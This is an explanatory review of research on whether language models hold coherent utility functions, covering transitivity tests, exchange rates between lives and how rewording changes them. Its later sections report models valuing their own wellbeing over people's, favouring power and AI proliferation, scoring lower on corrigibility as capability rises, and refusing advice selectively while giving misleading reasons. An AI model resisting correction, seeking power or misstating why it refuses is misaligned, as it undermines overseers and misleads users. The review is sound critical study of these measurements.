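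Post-training seems to make models' beliefs more stable. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned counterparts in four families. The tuned model's beliefs were more stable in 77.8 percent of matched comparisons, though the size of the effect varied a lot. The beliefs were about things like the locations of cities and the meanings of words. Preferences might behave differently, because training can correct a belief against the facts but has no such standard for most preferences.

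Some evidence also suggests that post-training changes which outcomes a model prefers. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 70B with Hermes 3.1, which has the same base weights but different post-training. Across 15 outcomes, the correlation between their preferences was only 0.05, while Llama's correlation with a DeepSeek model, which shares none of its weights, was 0.60. The researchers consider the question unsettled and propose repeating the comparison with a higher limit on response length.

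## Do a model's choices fit one utility function?

A Thurstonian or Bradley–Terry fit treats a model's contradictory choices as noise around a single ranking, but the model might have several rankings or none. Repeated answers can help distinguish these possibilities.

### A stricter test than looking for cycles

Suppose a model picks a horse over a kayak 70 percent of the time, and the kayak over a coffee mug 80 percent of the time. If each item has a fixed score and the same noise affects all of them, the horse's lead over the mug is at least as big as the kayak's, so the model should pick the horse over the mug at least 80 percent of the time. This condition is *strong stochastic transitivity*. Whenever a model picks A over B and B over C at least half of the time, it requires that

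P(A over C) ≥ max( P(A over B), P(B over C) ).

A model that picks the horse over the mug only 65 percent of the time violates the condition by 15 percentage points. Its choices contain no cycle, and the ranking horse, kayak, mug still predicts the more common answer for every pair, so neither a cycle count nor held-out accuracy would reveal the violation.

A mixture of rankings can violate strong stochastic transitivity even if each ranking is coherent. For example, a model might pick one of three rankings at random each time it answers: ABC, BCA or CAB, from best to worst. Its choices would then form a cycle, like those of the company board in Bales's example: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. Condorcet described this paradox for elections in 1785. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least two times in three, but A beats C only one time in three.

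Other mixtures pass the test. A model that uses the ranking ABC 60 percent of the time and its reverse 40 percent of the time will pick A over B, B over C, and A over C 60 percent of the time each. A model that follows ABC a fifth of the time and otherwise chooses at random between the two items would produce the same percentages. Pairwise choices therefore can't always show whether a model switches between two opposed rankings or occasionally follows one.

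### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla and colleagues applied this test to seven open-weight models. They used four sets of 50 items and asked the models which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

The researchers ranked the items by how often a model chose each one overall, then averaged the size of the violations across all trios. Chance alone produces some violations, so they estimated its effect by fitting a curve in which the probability of choosing an item could only rise with its overall lead over the other item, and simulating 1,000 sets of answers from it. The real violations were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. They remained when the researchers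 looked at one prompt and one order at a time, so changes in wording and position can't fully explain them.

The excess was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With enough answers, a test can detect departures from a single ranking that are too small to matter.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own weight π and its own rate of random choice. They summarise the weights as an effective number of rankings,

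exp(−Σ π ln π),

which is 2 for two equally weighted rankings and about 1.4 for two with weights of 90 and 10 percent. The table gives their estimates, with asterisks where the fitting procedure did not converge well.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
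| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

The figures close to 5 are near the limit the researchers set, and in their simulations the method was less accurate with five rankings than with fewer. Gemma 4 31B fails the test for a single ranking on all four tasks, yet the mixture contains only one ranking on three of them. Its excess violations were between 1 and 3 points, so one ranking is evidently a good approximation, though not an exact one.

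The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But extra rankings don't necessarily reflect extra sets of values. Denver is the 19th largest American city. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's dominant ranking it comes 41st of the 50 cities, while in two others, with a combined weight of 41 percent, it comes third. This disagreement reflects confusion about Denver's size, and some of the model's apparent moral pluralism could be confusion too.

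For human answers to the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 2.57. The largest component, with 59 percent of the weight, tended to favor sparing children and pregnant women, and Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled it. Another, with 26 percent, tended to favor sparing doctors, executives and people who were obeying the law. But the human data pool the votes of many people, each of whom may have had only one ranking, while each model's figure comes from a single network. Finding several rankings in one network would be less surprising if, as the many-characters account holds, a network learns to write as many different people.

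Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that no independent evidence confirms the rankings they infer. One way to check would be to ask a model many of the questions within a single conversation. If the model adopts one ranking per conversation, the contradictions should appear only between conversations, not within them.

### When some options are noisier than others

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with random noise can explain these choices. They name the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues as one they reject. But such a model implies strong stochastic transitivity only if the noise is the same for every option, and Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome its own variance.

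Unequal variances can make a big difference. Let A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 4. The Thurstonian formula gives

P(A over B) = Φ(0.5 / 0.14) ≈ 0.9998,
P(B over C) = Φ(0.5 / 4.00) ≈ 0.55,
P(A over C) = Φ(1 / 4.00) ≈ 0.60.

The condition requires the last figure to be at least 0.9998, so this model violates it by 40 percentage points even though it has only one ranking. An outcome like C might be a vaguely worded event that the model interprets as wonderful on one occasion and terrible on the next.

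A majority cycle is stronger evidence, because in a Thurstonian model the option with the higher mean wins more than half of the time, whatever the variances. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's choices among the athlete, the executive and the old woman, which counts against a single ranking if all three majorities are real. But fifty items form 19,600 trios, and a few will cycle by chance when the choices are close. The most informative figure would be the number of cycles in which every majority is well above half.

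A single ranking predicts many of a model's choices very well. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a separate ranking for each of seven models on each of four topics: religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and 88.9 percent in the worst case. These results are compatible with those of Chawla and colleagues, because accuracy depends only on which option wins. In the example with unequal variances, the ranking ABC would score 100 percent.

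### Do stated prices add up?

A model can rank options consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. To test for this, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a user's tastes and asked for the most that user would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In separate prompts, they showed the models two offers with prices and asked how much the price of one would have to change to make the offers equally attractive.

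If a model answers that a user would pay $500 for one room and $420 for another, and both cost $300, then the second must become $80 cheaper to match the first. If the model answers $30 when asked directly how much cheaper the second must be, no assignment of dollar values fits all three answers. This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user whichever room they take, which is reasonable for small sums but less so for rents that strain a budget.

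Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages, so random variation between answers can't explain a persistent mismatch. They divided the questions into nine groups per model and looked for the dollar values that best fitted each group. A model failed in a group if even those values didn't match its answers. Five of the models failed in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The typical error was 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9 percent for hotels. Qwen had the largest error on hotels, so it probably failed less often because its answers varied more, which makes a mismatch harder to establish, and not because it was more consistent.

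Most of the inconsistency came from changing the type of question. The two types gave significantly different answers in 42 to 88 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2 to 12.5 percent, they clearly favoured opposite options, so the question type sometimes changed even which option ranked higher. The sum of a series of small comparisons also often differed from the direct comparison, but those differences were generally smaller and seldom reversed a preference.

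The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so these results don't directly show that their own preferences are inconsistent. Ford and colleagues also collected no human answers, and they note that the amounts people say they would pay shift with framing too. People are fairly consistent when they simply rank items. In the research they review, cycles in people's preferences occur mostly among items of nearly equal value, and gross violations of transitivity are rare after accounting for response noise.

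Models can look much more consistent when the format stays fixed. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes experiments in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods at varying prices. They scored the choices with an index of how much the budgets must shrink to remove every contradiction. Suppose a shopper buys basket X when Y would have cost 10 percent less, and later buys Y when X would have cost 3 percent less. Ignoring savings of up to 3 percent removes the contradiction, so the index is 0.97. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997, better than people in comparable experiments. Andrews notes that the tests left limited room for contradictions because they used few budgets and only two goods. He also cites Wen's finding that assigning a model a specialist role, such as economist, made its budget choices substantially less consistent.

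### Choosing between gambles

To test the expected utility property, Mazeika and colleagues added gambles to their list of outcomes, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and a 50 percent chance of $0. They fitted a utility to each gamble from the model's forced choices and compared it with the gamble's expected utility. If $100 has a utility of 1.2 and $0 has a utility of −0.4, the gamble's expected utility is 0.4. A fitted utility of 0.7 would be an error of 0.3.

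The average error fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.874. It also fell for gambles with no stated probabilities, such as a bet on the result of a coming election, where the model had to estimate the odds itself. A good fit to choices between guaranteed outcomes does not ensure these results, because the distances between utilities, inferred from how often a model's answers split, may not predict how it values gambles.

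Even so, the error scale on their chart starts at 0.3, and the utilities mostly lie between −3 and 3, so the best models still deviated noticeably from expected utility. Part of the trend may also arise because stronger models are less noisy in general. Weaker models give more erratic answers about everything, which would increase the error even if they treated gambles no differently from other outcomes. Measuring each outcome's utility twice and comparing the results would show how much of the error is unrelated to gambles.

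Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions in *Sparks of Rationality* and found that models complied more when they reasoned before answering. But when testing continuity and independence, they told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so the model could pass those two tests with correct arithmetic alone.

Their later experiments set no such goal, and the reasoning models still tended to choose whichever option paid more on average. A small model, Qwen3 4B, switched sharply from a sure sum to a gamble once the gamble's average payoff was higher. Unlike most people, it treated probabilities almost at face value and showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains. But it strongly preferred an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls to one with an unknown mix, when red paid the same in both. Most of the models preferred the known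 mix far more consistently than people typically do. An instruction-tuned OLMo model seemed to be an exception, but its choices largely followed the order of the options.

A model can prefer the known urn without violating expected utility theory, because it might believe that the unknown urn has less red in it. It violates the theory if it also prefers the known urn when black pays, because it would then have to think that red and black are each less than 50 percent likely to be drawn from the unknown urn. Tak and colleagues had only red pay, so their result can't distinguish a violation from a belief that the unknown urn has less red.

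### Separating beliefs from utilities

The urns illustrate a general problem. When an experimenter doesn't state the probabilities, any choice depends on both what the model believes and what it wants. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, represents both in a single statistical model. *Subjective* expected utility is expected utility calculated with the chooser's own probabilities. The probability of choosing option *r* is

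P(*r*) = e^(α EU(*r*)) / Σ e^(α EU(*s*)),

where the sum covers all the options on offer and α measures how reliably the chooser picks the best one. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows it approaches strict maximisation.

Helzner fitted this choice rule to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which chose between insurance claims to investigate and between urn gambles. GPT-4o became less sensitive to expected utility as the sampling temperature rose. On the urns, its estimated sensitivity, α, fell from 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at 1.5. That drop lowers the chance of choosing the better of two gambles from 90 to 74 percent when their expected utilities differ by 0.02, on a scale from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best. The results for Claude were inconclusive. On the insurance task, a trend would have had to be about twelve times as steep as the one Helzner observed for the experiment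 to detect it reliably.

A high α means that a model's choices closely follow some combination of beliefs and utilities, but the data barely constrained which combination. A pessimist who values a prize moderately can make the same choices as an optimist who values it differently. An observer could therefore be unsure of a model's goals even if the model follows expected utility closely. Helzner also warns against reading α as a general score for rationality, because it depends on the task and on the assumptions of the fit.

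Asking a model for its probability estimates removes part of this uncertainty. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models accepted or declined contracts they might fail to complete, and estimated their chances of success. The researchers used those estimates to calculate each model's utility for money, which always increased with wealth. This method assumes that the model chooses according to the probabilities it reports.

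### Does a model value things as means?

An agent with goals should value some outcomes because of what they lead to. Mazeika and colleagues looked for this in 20 small scenarios. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and then is either promoted or burns out and leaves. Hard work gives him a 70 percent chance of promotion, compared with 20 percent otherwise. If promotion is worth 1 and burning out is worth −1, then working hard should be worth

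0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4,

and not working hard should be worth −0.6. For each scenario, the researchers found the values of the two end states that best fitted all four of the model's utilities, then measured the remaining error.

The error was lower in more capable models (correlation −0.556), though this relationship was weaker than for gambles. As a control, the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that working hard made promotion less likely. The error was then much higher and hardly varied with capability.

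The control shows that the utilities match how the world usually works, but they would also match if the model valued nothing as a means to an end. "Works hard" and "is promoted" both sound like good news, so a model that rated each sentence by its tone would give both high utilities. That model would pass the test with realistic probabilities and fail it with reversed ones. A better test would be to tell the model that hard work ruins people's chances of promotion at Bob's company, then check whether it values working hard less.

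### How much inconsistency is too much?

No model meets the conditions exactly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* sensibly treats them as ideals and measures how close a model comes, but calling a model "approximately coherent" then requires a limit on how far it can fall short. A natural limit is the point at which a fitted utility function no longer predicts the model's choices better than guessing. How soon a model reaches that point depends on the kind of inconsistency.

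Averaging can remove a lot of purely random noise. Suppose a model follows its ranking a fifth of the time and otherwise chooses between two options at random. It picks the higher-ranked option 60 percent of the time. Over 20 answers, that option wins a majority about 76 percent of the time, and over a thousand answers it almost always does. A study that repeated every question often enough would therefore find that the ranking predicts the majority choice almost perfectly. But the ranking would mispredict 40 percent of individual answers, and a user usually gets only one.

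Averaging over more answers doesn't remove structured inconsistency. If a model's answers come from an even mixture of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, any one of these rankings predicts only 56 percent of individual answers, however much data the researcher collects. A ranking is almost useless for a model whose cycle rate is near the 25 percent produced by coin tosses, but GPT-4o's rate is far lower, and one ranking describes most of its choices well.

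The difference in value between the options matters too. GPT-5.5's answers about hotels differed by an average of about $106 from the best-fitting set of dollar values. Those values could still identify the better of two rooms worth $400 apart to the user, but they would be little help in comparing rooms worth $30 apart. An average accuracy figure doesn't show this, and an agent's most consequential choices may be between options that are close in value.

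Predicting a model's choices in a new setting is a harder test of a utility function than predicting held-out answers to the same questionnaire. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) fitted a utility function together with several kinds of decision error, such as short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat the last move. They used three games in which a player's own payoff conflicts with the common good. A fit from one game had some predictive value in the others, whereas preferences measured with 15 standard tests did not consistently predict play. However, the models were instructed to act as people with particular priorities, so the fit may have captured the assigned persona rather than a preference the model would have had without it.

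## What values have been read off models, and do they survive rewording?

Fitted utilities also indicate what a model values. Mazeika and colleagues concluded from the utilities they fitted that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated this ratio from GPT-4o's answers to forced choices, and GPT-4o never made such a trade. The calculation can turn small differences in utility into large ratios.

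### How to compute an exchange rate between lives

The researchers wrote outcomes that differed in how many people from one country survive a terminal illness. They varied the country and the number, had the model choose between pairs, and fitted utilities in the usual way. Then they fitted a curve for each country,

U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*,

where *N* is the number of people, *b* is the utility of saving one person, and *a* is how fast utility rises with the number. The exchange rate between two countries compares the numbers of people that have the same utility.

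Suppose, with invented figures, that *a* is 0.5 for both Japan and the United States, while *b* is 0 for Japan and −1.15 for the United States. Saving one Japanese person then has a utility of 0, and the equivalent number of Americans solves

0.5 ln(*N*) − 1.15 = 0, so *N* = e^2.3 ≈ 10.

Halving the gap in utility would reduce the ratio from 10 to 3.2, because the formula exponentiates the gap. The ratio can also depend on how many lives are being compared. If *a* were 0.6 for the United States, one Japanese life would be worth 6.8 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives would be worth only about 315 American lives. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to report a single rate for each pair.

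The curves fit well, though the researchers excluded any that didn't, and the underlying utilities are noisier. When the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran some of the experiments with the published code, a few sums of money came out in the wrong order, with $600,000 scoring above $800,000. Mazeika replied that comparing every pair mostly fixes the order, and that comparing only a sample of pairs gives utilities that correlate above 0.9 with those from the full comparison.

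### Nationality, self-interest, power and correction

GPT-4o's exchange rates ranked Nigerian lives highest, followed by Pakistani, Indian, Brazilian, Chinese, Japanese, Italian, French, German, British and American lives. In a similar calculation for religion, the model valued one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

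They also compared years of healthy life for particular individuals. GPT-4o appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of another AI agent above that of Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin.

To measure attraction to power, the researchers scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and correlated the scores with each model's utilities. More capable models were more averse to coercive power (attraction to it had a correlation of −0.636 with MMLU score), though a few capable models still favoured it. Attraction to non-coercive power hardly varied with capability. The paper describes this attraction as low in its main text but moderately high in its appendix. Models also moderately favoured outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves multiply, again with little relation to capability.

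Another test measured *corrigibility*, the willingness to accept correction, including changes to one's values. The researchers described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and fitted utilities to those futures. In more capable models, reversals of strong preferences tended to have lower utilities than reversals of weak ones. Corrigibility scores had a correlation of −0.64 with MMLU scores. Mazeika and colleagues call the pattern concerning but say it doesn't indicate that today's models actively resist changes to their values.

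The trend is weak evidence even of reluctance to be corrected. A future in which the model prefers an asteroid strike to a fall in poverty is bad on almost any view, and a model could rate it as bad while still letting its developers correct it. The trend might also come from cleaner measurement. Weaker models give noisier answers, which push correlations towards zero, so the score could move away from zero as models improved even if their attitudes stayed the same. A better test would describe a change that the developers wanted for a stated reason.

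The researchers also tested models' patience by having them choose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls steeply at first and then levels off. An exponential curve, in which value falls by the same proportion every month, fitted much less well. The hyperbolic curve fitted more capable models better. People also discount hyperbolically, which makes their choices inconsistent over time. Someone may prefer $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, but want the $1,000 once the year is up. If larger models discount this way, they are becoming less coherent in one respect while their rankings become more consistent.

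### Saving lives or hearing news?

Nostalgebraist argued that the models were often answering a different question from the one the paper discussed. The prompt presents each option as an observation about the world and doesn't state that choosing one rules out the other.

For example, GPT-4o-mini chose between $30 for itself and one Muslim being saved from a terminal illness. When the options were listed in one order, it took the money 68 percent of the time. Its explanation was that the money was a tangible benefit, while the other option gave too little context about how saving this person would affect the wider world. That would be a strange answer from someone who thought taking the money meant the person would die. It makes more sense from someone comparing two pieces of news, since getting $30 from a stranger is much less common than someone recovering from an illness.

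The example itself is unreliable. With the options in the opposite order, the model almost always chose the life over the money. Mazeika tried the same prompt and got the life more than 95 percent of the time. When nostalgebraist ran it again with identical input, the model's probabilities varied from about 60 percent for the money to about 90 percent for the life. Mazeika also pointed out that money ranked below lives in the full results, which nostalgebraist had never disputed.

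The distinction between news and choices matters more when comparing lives by nationality. Nostalgebraist compared reports of a Nigerian and an American being saved from malaria. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so the surprising part of the Nigerian report is the rescue. In the American report, the surprising part is that anyone had malaria, which might mean an outbreak. A person who valued both lives equally could still think the Nigerian report was better news. Mazeika replied that the experiment specified only "terminal illness", which exists everywhere. That weakens the objection, but a model might still associate preventable deaths with some countries more than others.

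To remove the ambiguity, nostalgebraist reworded each option to state what happens to both groups. The model had originally chosen between 600 Christians saved and 500 Muslims saved. In the new version, it chose between 600 Christians saved while 500 Muslims die, and 500 Muslims saved while 600 Christians die. With this wording, GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to equality.

| Value of one life | Original wording | Both fates stated |
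|---|---|---|
| Nigerian (Japanese = 1) | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American (Japanese = 1) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim (atheist = 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian (atheist = 1) | 0.17 | 0.73 |

With the new wording, the measured value of one Japanese life fell from 6.2 American lives to 1.7, and that of one atheist life fell from 5.9 Christian lives to 1.4.

The new ratios may not reflect GPT-4o's real values either. Mentioning deaths may trigger a trained reluctance to rank groups of people, and nostalgebraist expected other reasonable wordings to produce different ratios again. But if the original question was already about whom to save, saying so explicitly should have changed the ratios very little.

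Mazeika gave two replies that are hard to reconcile. One was that the prompts deliberately allow both options to happen, so that the model evaluates each against an assumed baseline. Saying what happens to both groups would then describe different states of the world, so the utilities should change. The other was that the illness prompts clearly imply that only one group survives, because they describe people "who would otherwise die". Nostalgebraist argued from the published code that the chart of countries came from a version without that phrase. Pirate Wires, an online magazine, attributes the chart to a measure labelled "deaths". The first reply is more plausible, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the ratios measure how much GPT-4o values a life.

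### Who is "you"?

The finding about self-interest has a similar problem. One chart by Mazeika and colleagues labels the recipient of the healthy years "You", and another labels the same recipient as GPT-4o's self-valuation. A model trained on human text might not take "you" to mean an AI.

Nostalgebraist tested this on a small scale with GPT-4o-mini. The model valued healthy years for "you" much more than healthy years for "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)", and valued those much more than healthy years for "an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture". The first drop suggests that the model doesn't automatically treat "you" as an AI. The second drop, where only the word "you" was removed, could reflect a trace of self-interest or a general habit of rating good things higher when they happen to the reader. Comparing "you" with "the user" and with a named rival assistant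 would help to distinguish these explanations.

### From an exchange rate to a willingness to trade

The AI safety researcher Olli Järviniemi objected to the phrase "willing to trade off" because readers would take it as a prediction of how GPT-4o behaves. They might expect the model to recommend sacrificing nearly ten Americans to save one Japanese person when asked about a war, to weight Japanese lives ten times as heavily when comparing charities, or to accept ten times as many workplace deaths among American employees as among Japanese ones when running a company. Järviniemi thought the results were very little evidence for any of these behaviors, and suggested putting the model in such settings and varying the nationalities.

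Mazeika answered that attitudes are worth studying even without evidence of action. If a person says they hate people from some country, that is worrying whether or not they would ever hurt anyone. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't justify describing a pattern of answers as a willingness to trade lives. It also assumes that the model's answers express an attitude, which is the point in dispute. The stated values don't clearly motivate models either. Zhou and Ackerman found that even with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives, models wrote no better than when nothing was at stake.

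### Which changes leave the utilities alone?

Mazeika and colleagues' main evidence of robustness comes from tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, changed the capitalisation, relabelled the options and rephrased the question, for example by asking which choice the model would select. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. Mazeika also reported similar results for the illness prompt with and without the phrase about people who would otherwise die.

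The researchers then placed the questions inside long records of software work, in which the model had been fixing bugs. The utilities again correlated strongly with the originals. The researchers also tracked seven outcomes at ten points along such records and found almost no drift. This suggests that a long context doesn't by itself disturb the utilities. But the code was unrelated to the questions, and a long conversation about immigration or medical triage would be a harder test.

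Changing the persona had a large effect. When the researchers told a model to answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. Mazeika accepted that personas change the values and claimed only that the default persona's values are stable. This fits the persona selection model, in which preferences belong to the Assistant character.

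*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tests ordinary deployment contexts instead of politicians, and reports that the context changes a model's preferences. It repeats the utility experiment in five contexts with 50 outcomes, including lives saved in seven world regions. With so few outcomes, it can compare every pair, which removes the sampling problem behind the misordered sums of money. It also includes "no change" as an outcome with a utility of zero, to show whether a model regards each other outcome as better or worse than no change. The exchange rates alone can't show this.

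Letting models reason before answering also changes the values they express. Mazeika told nostalgebraist that it brings the exchange rates much closer to 1, and agreed that "there isn't a single utility function in the models". He compared the values expressed without and with reasoning to people's quick and considered judgements. The version of the paper published at NeurIPS later in 2025 omits the reasoning results, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. If it is large, the original rates are a poor guide to models that normally reason before they act.

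### Newer models, same questions

In October 2025 the pseudonymous writer Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models, using categories such as race, sex and immigration status. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving white people from terminal illness one-eighth as much as saving Black people and one-eighteenth as much as saving South Asians. GPT-5 valued white people about one-twentieth as much as the other racial groups, which it valued almost equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 gave results similar to GPT-5's. Every model preferred saving women to saving men, usually by a smaller margin, though the ratio reached 4.35 to 1 for GPT-5 Mini. Only Grok 4 Fast was roughly egalitarian about both race and sex, and Arctotherium believed this was deliberate.

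These results show that GPT-4o isn't the only model with unequal exchange rates. It is still unclear what the rates mean, because the results come from a similar method with the same ambiguities.

The immigration results show the effect of wording most clearly. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other category in the comparison, and "illegal aliens" less than any except agents of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. The two phrases describe largely the same people. The model seems to have responded to the tone of the phrase, or to the kind of writer who would use it, more than to the people it refers to.

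The same comparison produced the most extreme ratio, with one undocumented immigrant worth about 7,000 ICE agents. If both curves have a slope of 0.25, a utility gap of only 2.2 is enough to produce a ratio that large, and this is well within the usual range of fitted utilities.

Forced choices also prevent a model from answering that lives are equal. In 2025, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell measured models' cultural preferences using Likert scales, on which the respondent marks how strongly they lean one way or the other. They found that including or omitting a neutral option could produce very different results. They connected this to the finding about American, Chinese and Pakistani lives, and warned that preferences measured in one narrow setting can give a wrong impression of how a model behaves in others.

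The lack of a neutral option can't fully explain the high exchange rates, though. A model that used nationality only to break ties would still save two Americans over one Japanese person, and its exchange rate would be close to 1. A model reaches a ratio of six or ten only if it chooses the smaller group fairly often. Offering "no preference" in those cases would show whether it favours the smaller group or picks it only because it has to pick one.

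### Rankings and ratios

GPT-4o's rankings held up better than its ratios when nostalgebraist changed the wording. It still ranked Nigerian lives above Japanese lives, and Japanese above American. It also still ranked Muslim lives above atheist lives, and atheist above Christian. But the gaps narrowed so much that nostalgebraist wasn't sure the last one differed from equality. Rewording can change rankings too, as the two names for the same immigrants show.

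This helps explain how Mazeika and nostalgebraist could both be right about their own experiments. The robustness tests use correlations, which don't depend on scale. If every gap between utilities shrank to a third of its size, the correlation would still be 1. The logarithms of nostalgebraist's two sets of rates for Nigeria, Japan and the United States correlate above 0.999, even though the ratio between Japanese and American lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7. Three countries are too few to prove much, but a test based on correlations could easily miss this kind of change.

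For many purposes, the ratio matters more than the ranking. A ranking predicts that GPT-4o will save one Japanese person over one American, but not what it will do when the numbers differ, which is the kind of trade-off an agent with a goal would have to make. A rate of 6.2 implies that the model would save one Japanese person over two to six Americans, while a rate of 1.7 implies that it would save the Americans in each case.

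## Do the measured preferences affect what models do?

An exchange rate between lives matters much less if it appears only when someone asks a model about lives. Mazeika and colleagues went a little beyond forced choices by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. They counted how often a model named the option ranked highest by its fitted utilities. This share rose with capability and exceeded 60 percent in the largest models.

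The utilities therefore predict more than the letters "A" and "B". But no painting was at risk, and the models gave up nothing by naming one. A model might also give the same answer in both formats because one painting is the most famous, in which case both answers would reflect how much people have written about it. A better test gives the model another task and checks whether it does the task differently when an outcome it prefers is at stake.

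### Advice and refusals

The UK AI Security Institute ran a test of this kind on five frontier models from two unnamed developers. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had each model choose between every pair of 72 entities that a user might donate to. They used the choices to compute Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They also asked the models to rank 36 of the entities directly. The two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

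In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which of two entities the user should donate to. The rankings implied by this advice correlated with the models' preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

Preferences measured in one conversation predict a model's donation advice in another, so models are less likely to recommend charities they rank low. But their advice on pairs of charities agreed with the preferences at least as closely as the two measures of preference agreed with each other, so the models may have treated "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" as nearly the same question. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, and Slama and colleagues note that this may have invited the models to use their own preferences.

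Refusals are less direct evidence of a preference, but they occur without anyone asking the model for its opinion. The researchers repeated each donation question up to 100 times until the model answered. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three models also gave different reasons for refusing. When they refused to advise on the entities they ranked highest, they said 96 to 99 percent of the time that the decision was a personal one. For the entities they ranked lowest, this fell to between 51 and 61 percent, and they more often said that they had to stay neutral. A user could not notice this pattern from a single refusal.

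These are correlations, so something else could cause both the low rankings and the refusals. For example, if developers train models to be careful about controversial organisations, a model might rank those organisations low and also avoid advising on them.

### Working for a preferred outcome

Slama and colleagues also tested whether preferences affect the quality of a model's work. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and told the model that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a named entity. Two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. The effects were tiny. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 percent for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

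They found no effect on two sets of agentic tasks, GAIA (which requires tools such as web search) and Cybench (hacking challenges). But they compared only each model's five favourite and five least favourite entities, with 1,325 attempts per group on GAIA and 400 on Cybench, so they would probably have missed an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

Reading a short passage also leaves little room for extra effort. Zhou and Ackerman looked for tasks that leave more room. In a post about the work, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman says they first tried a strong appeal for effort on standard science, mathematics and programming tests, but scores didn't improve. The same appeal did improve persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese, so they used those tasks.

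In the writing contest described earlier, winning led to an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. For example, a winning essay about bike lanes might fund a conservation project expected to save 60 giant pandas. A panel of three language models judged 8,400 pairs of texts. Zhou and Ackerman ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt.

| Versions compared | Share of wins for the first version | 95% interval |
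|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

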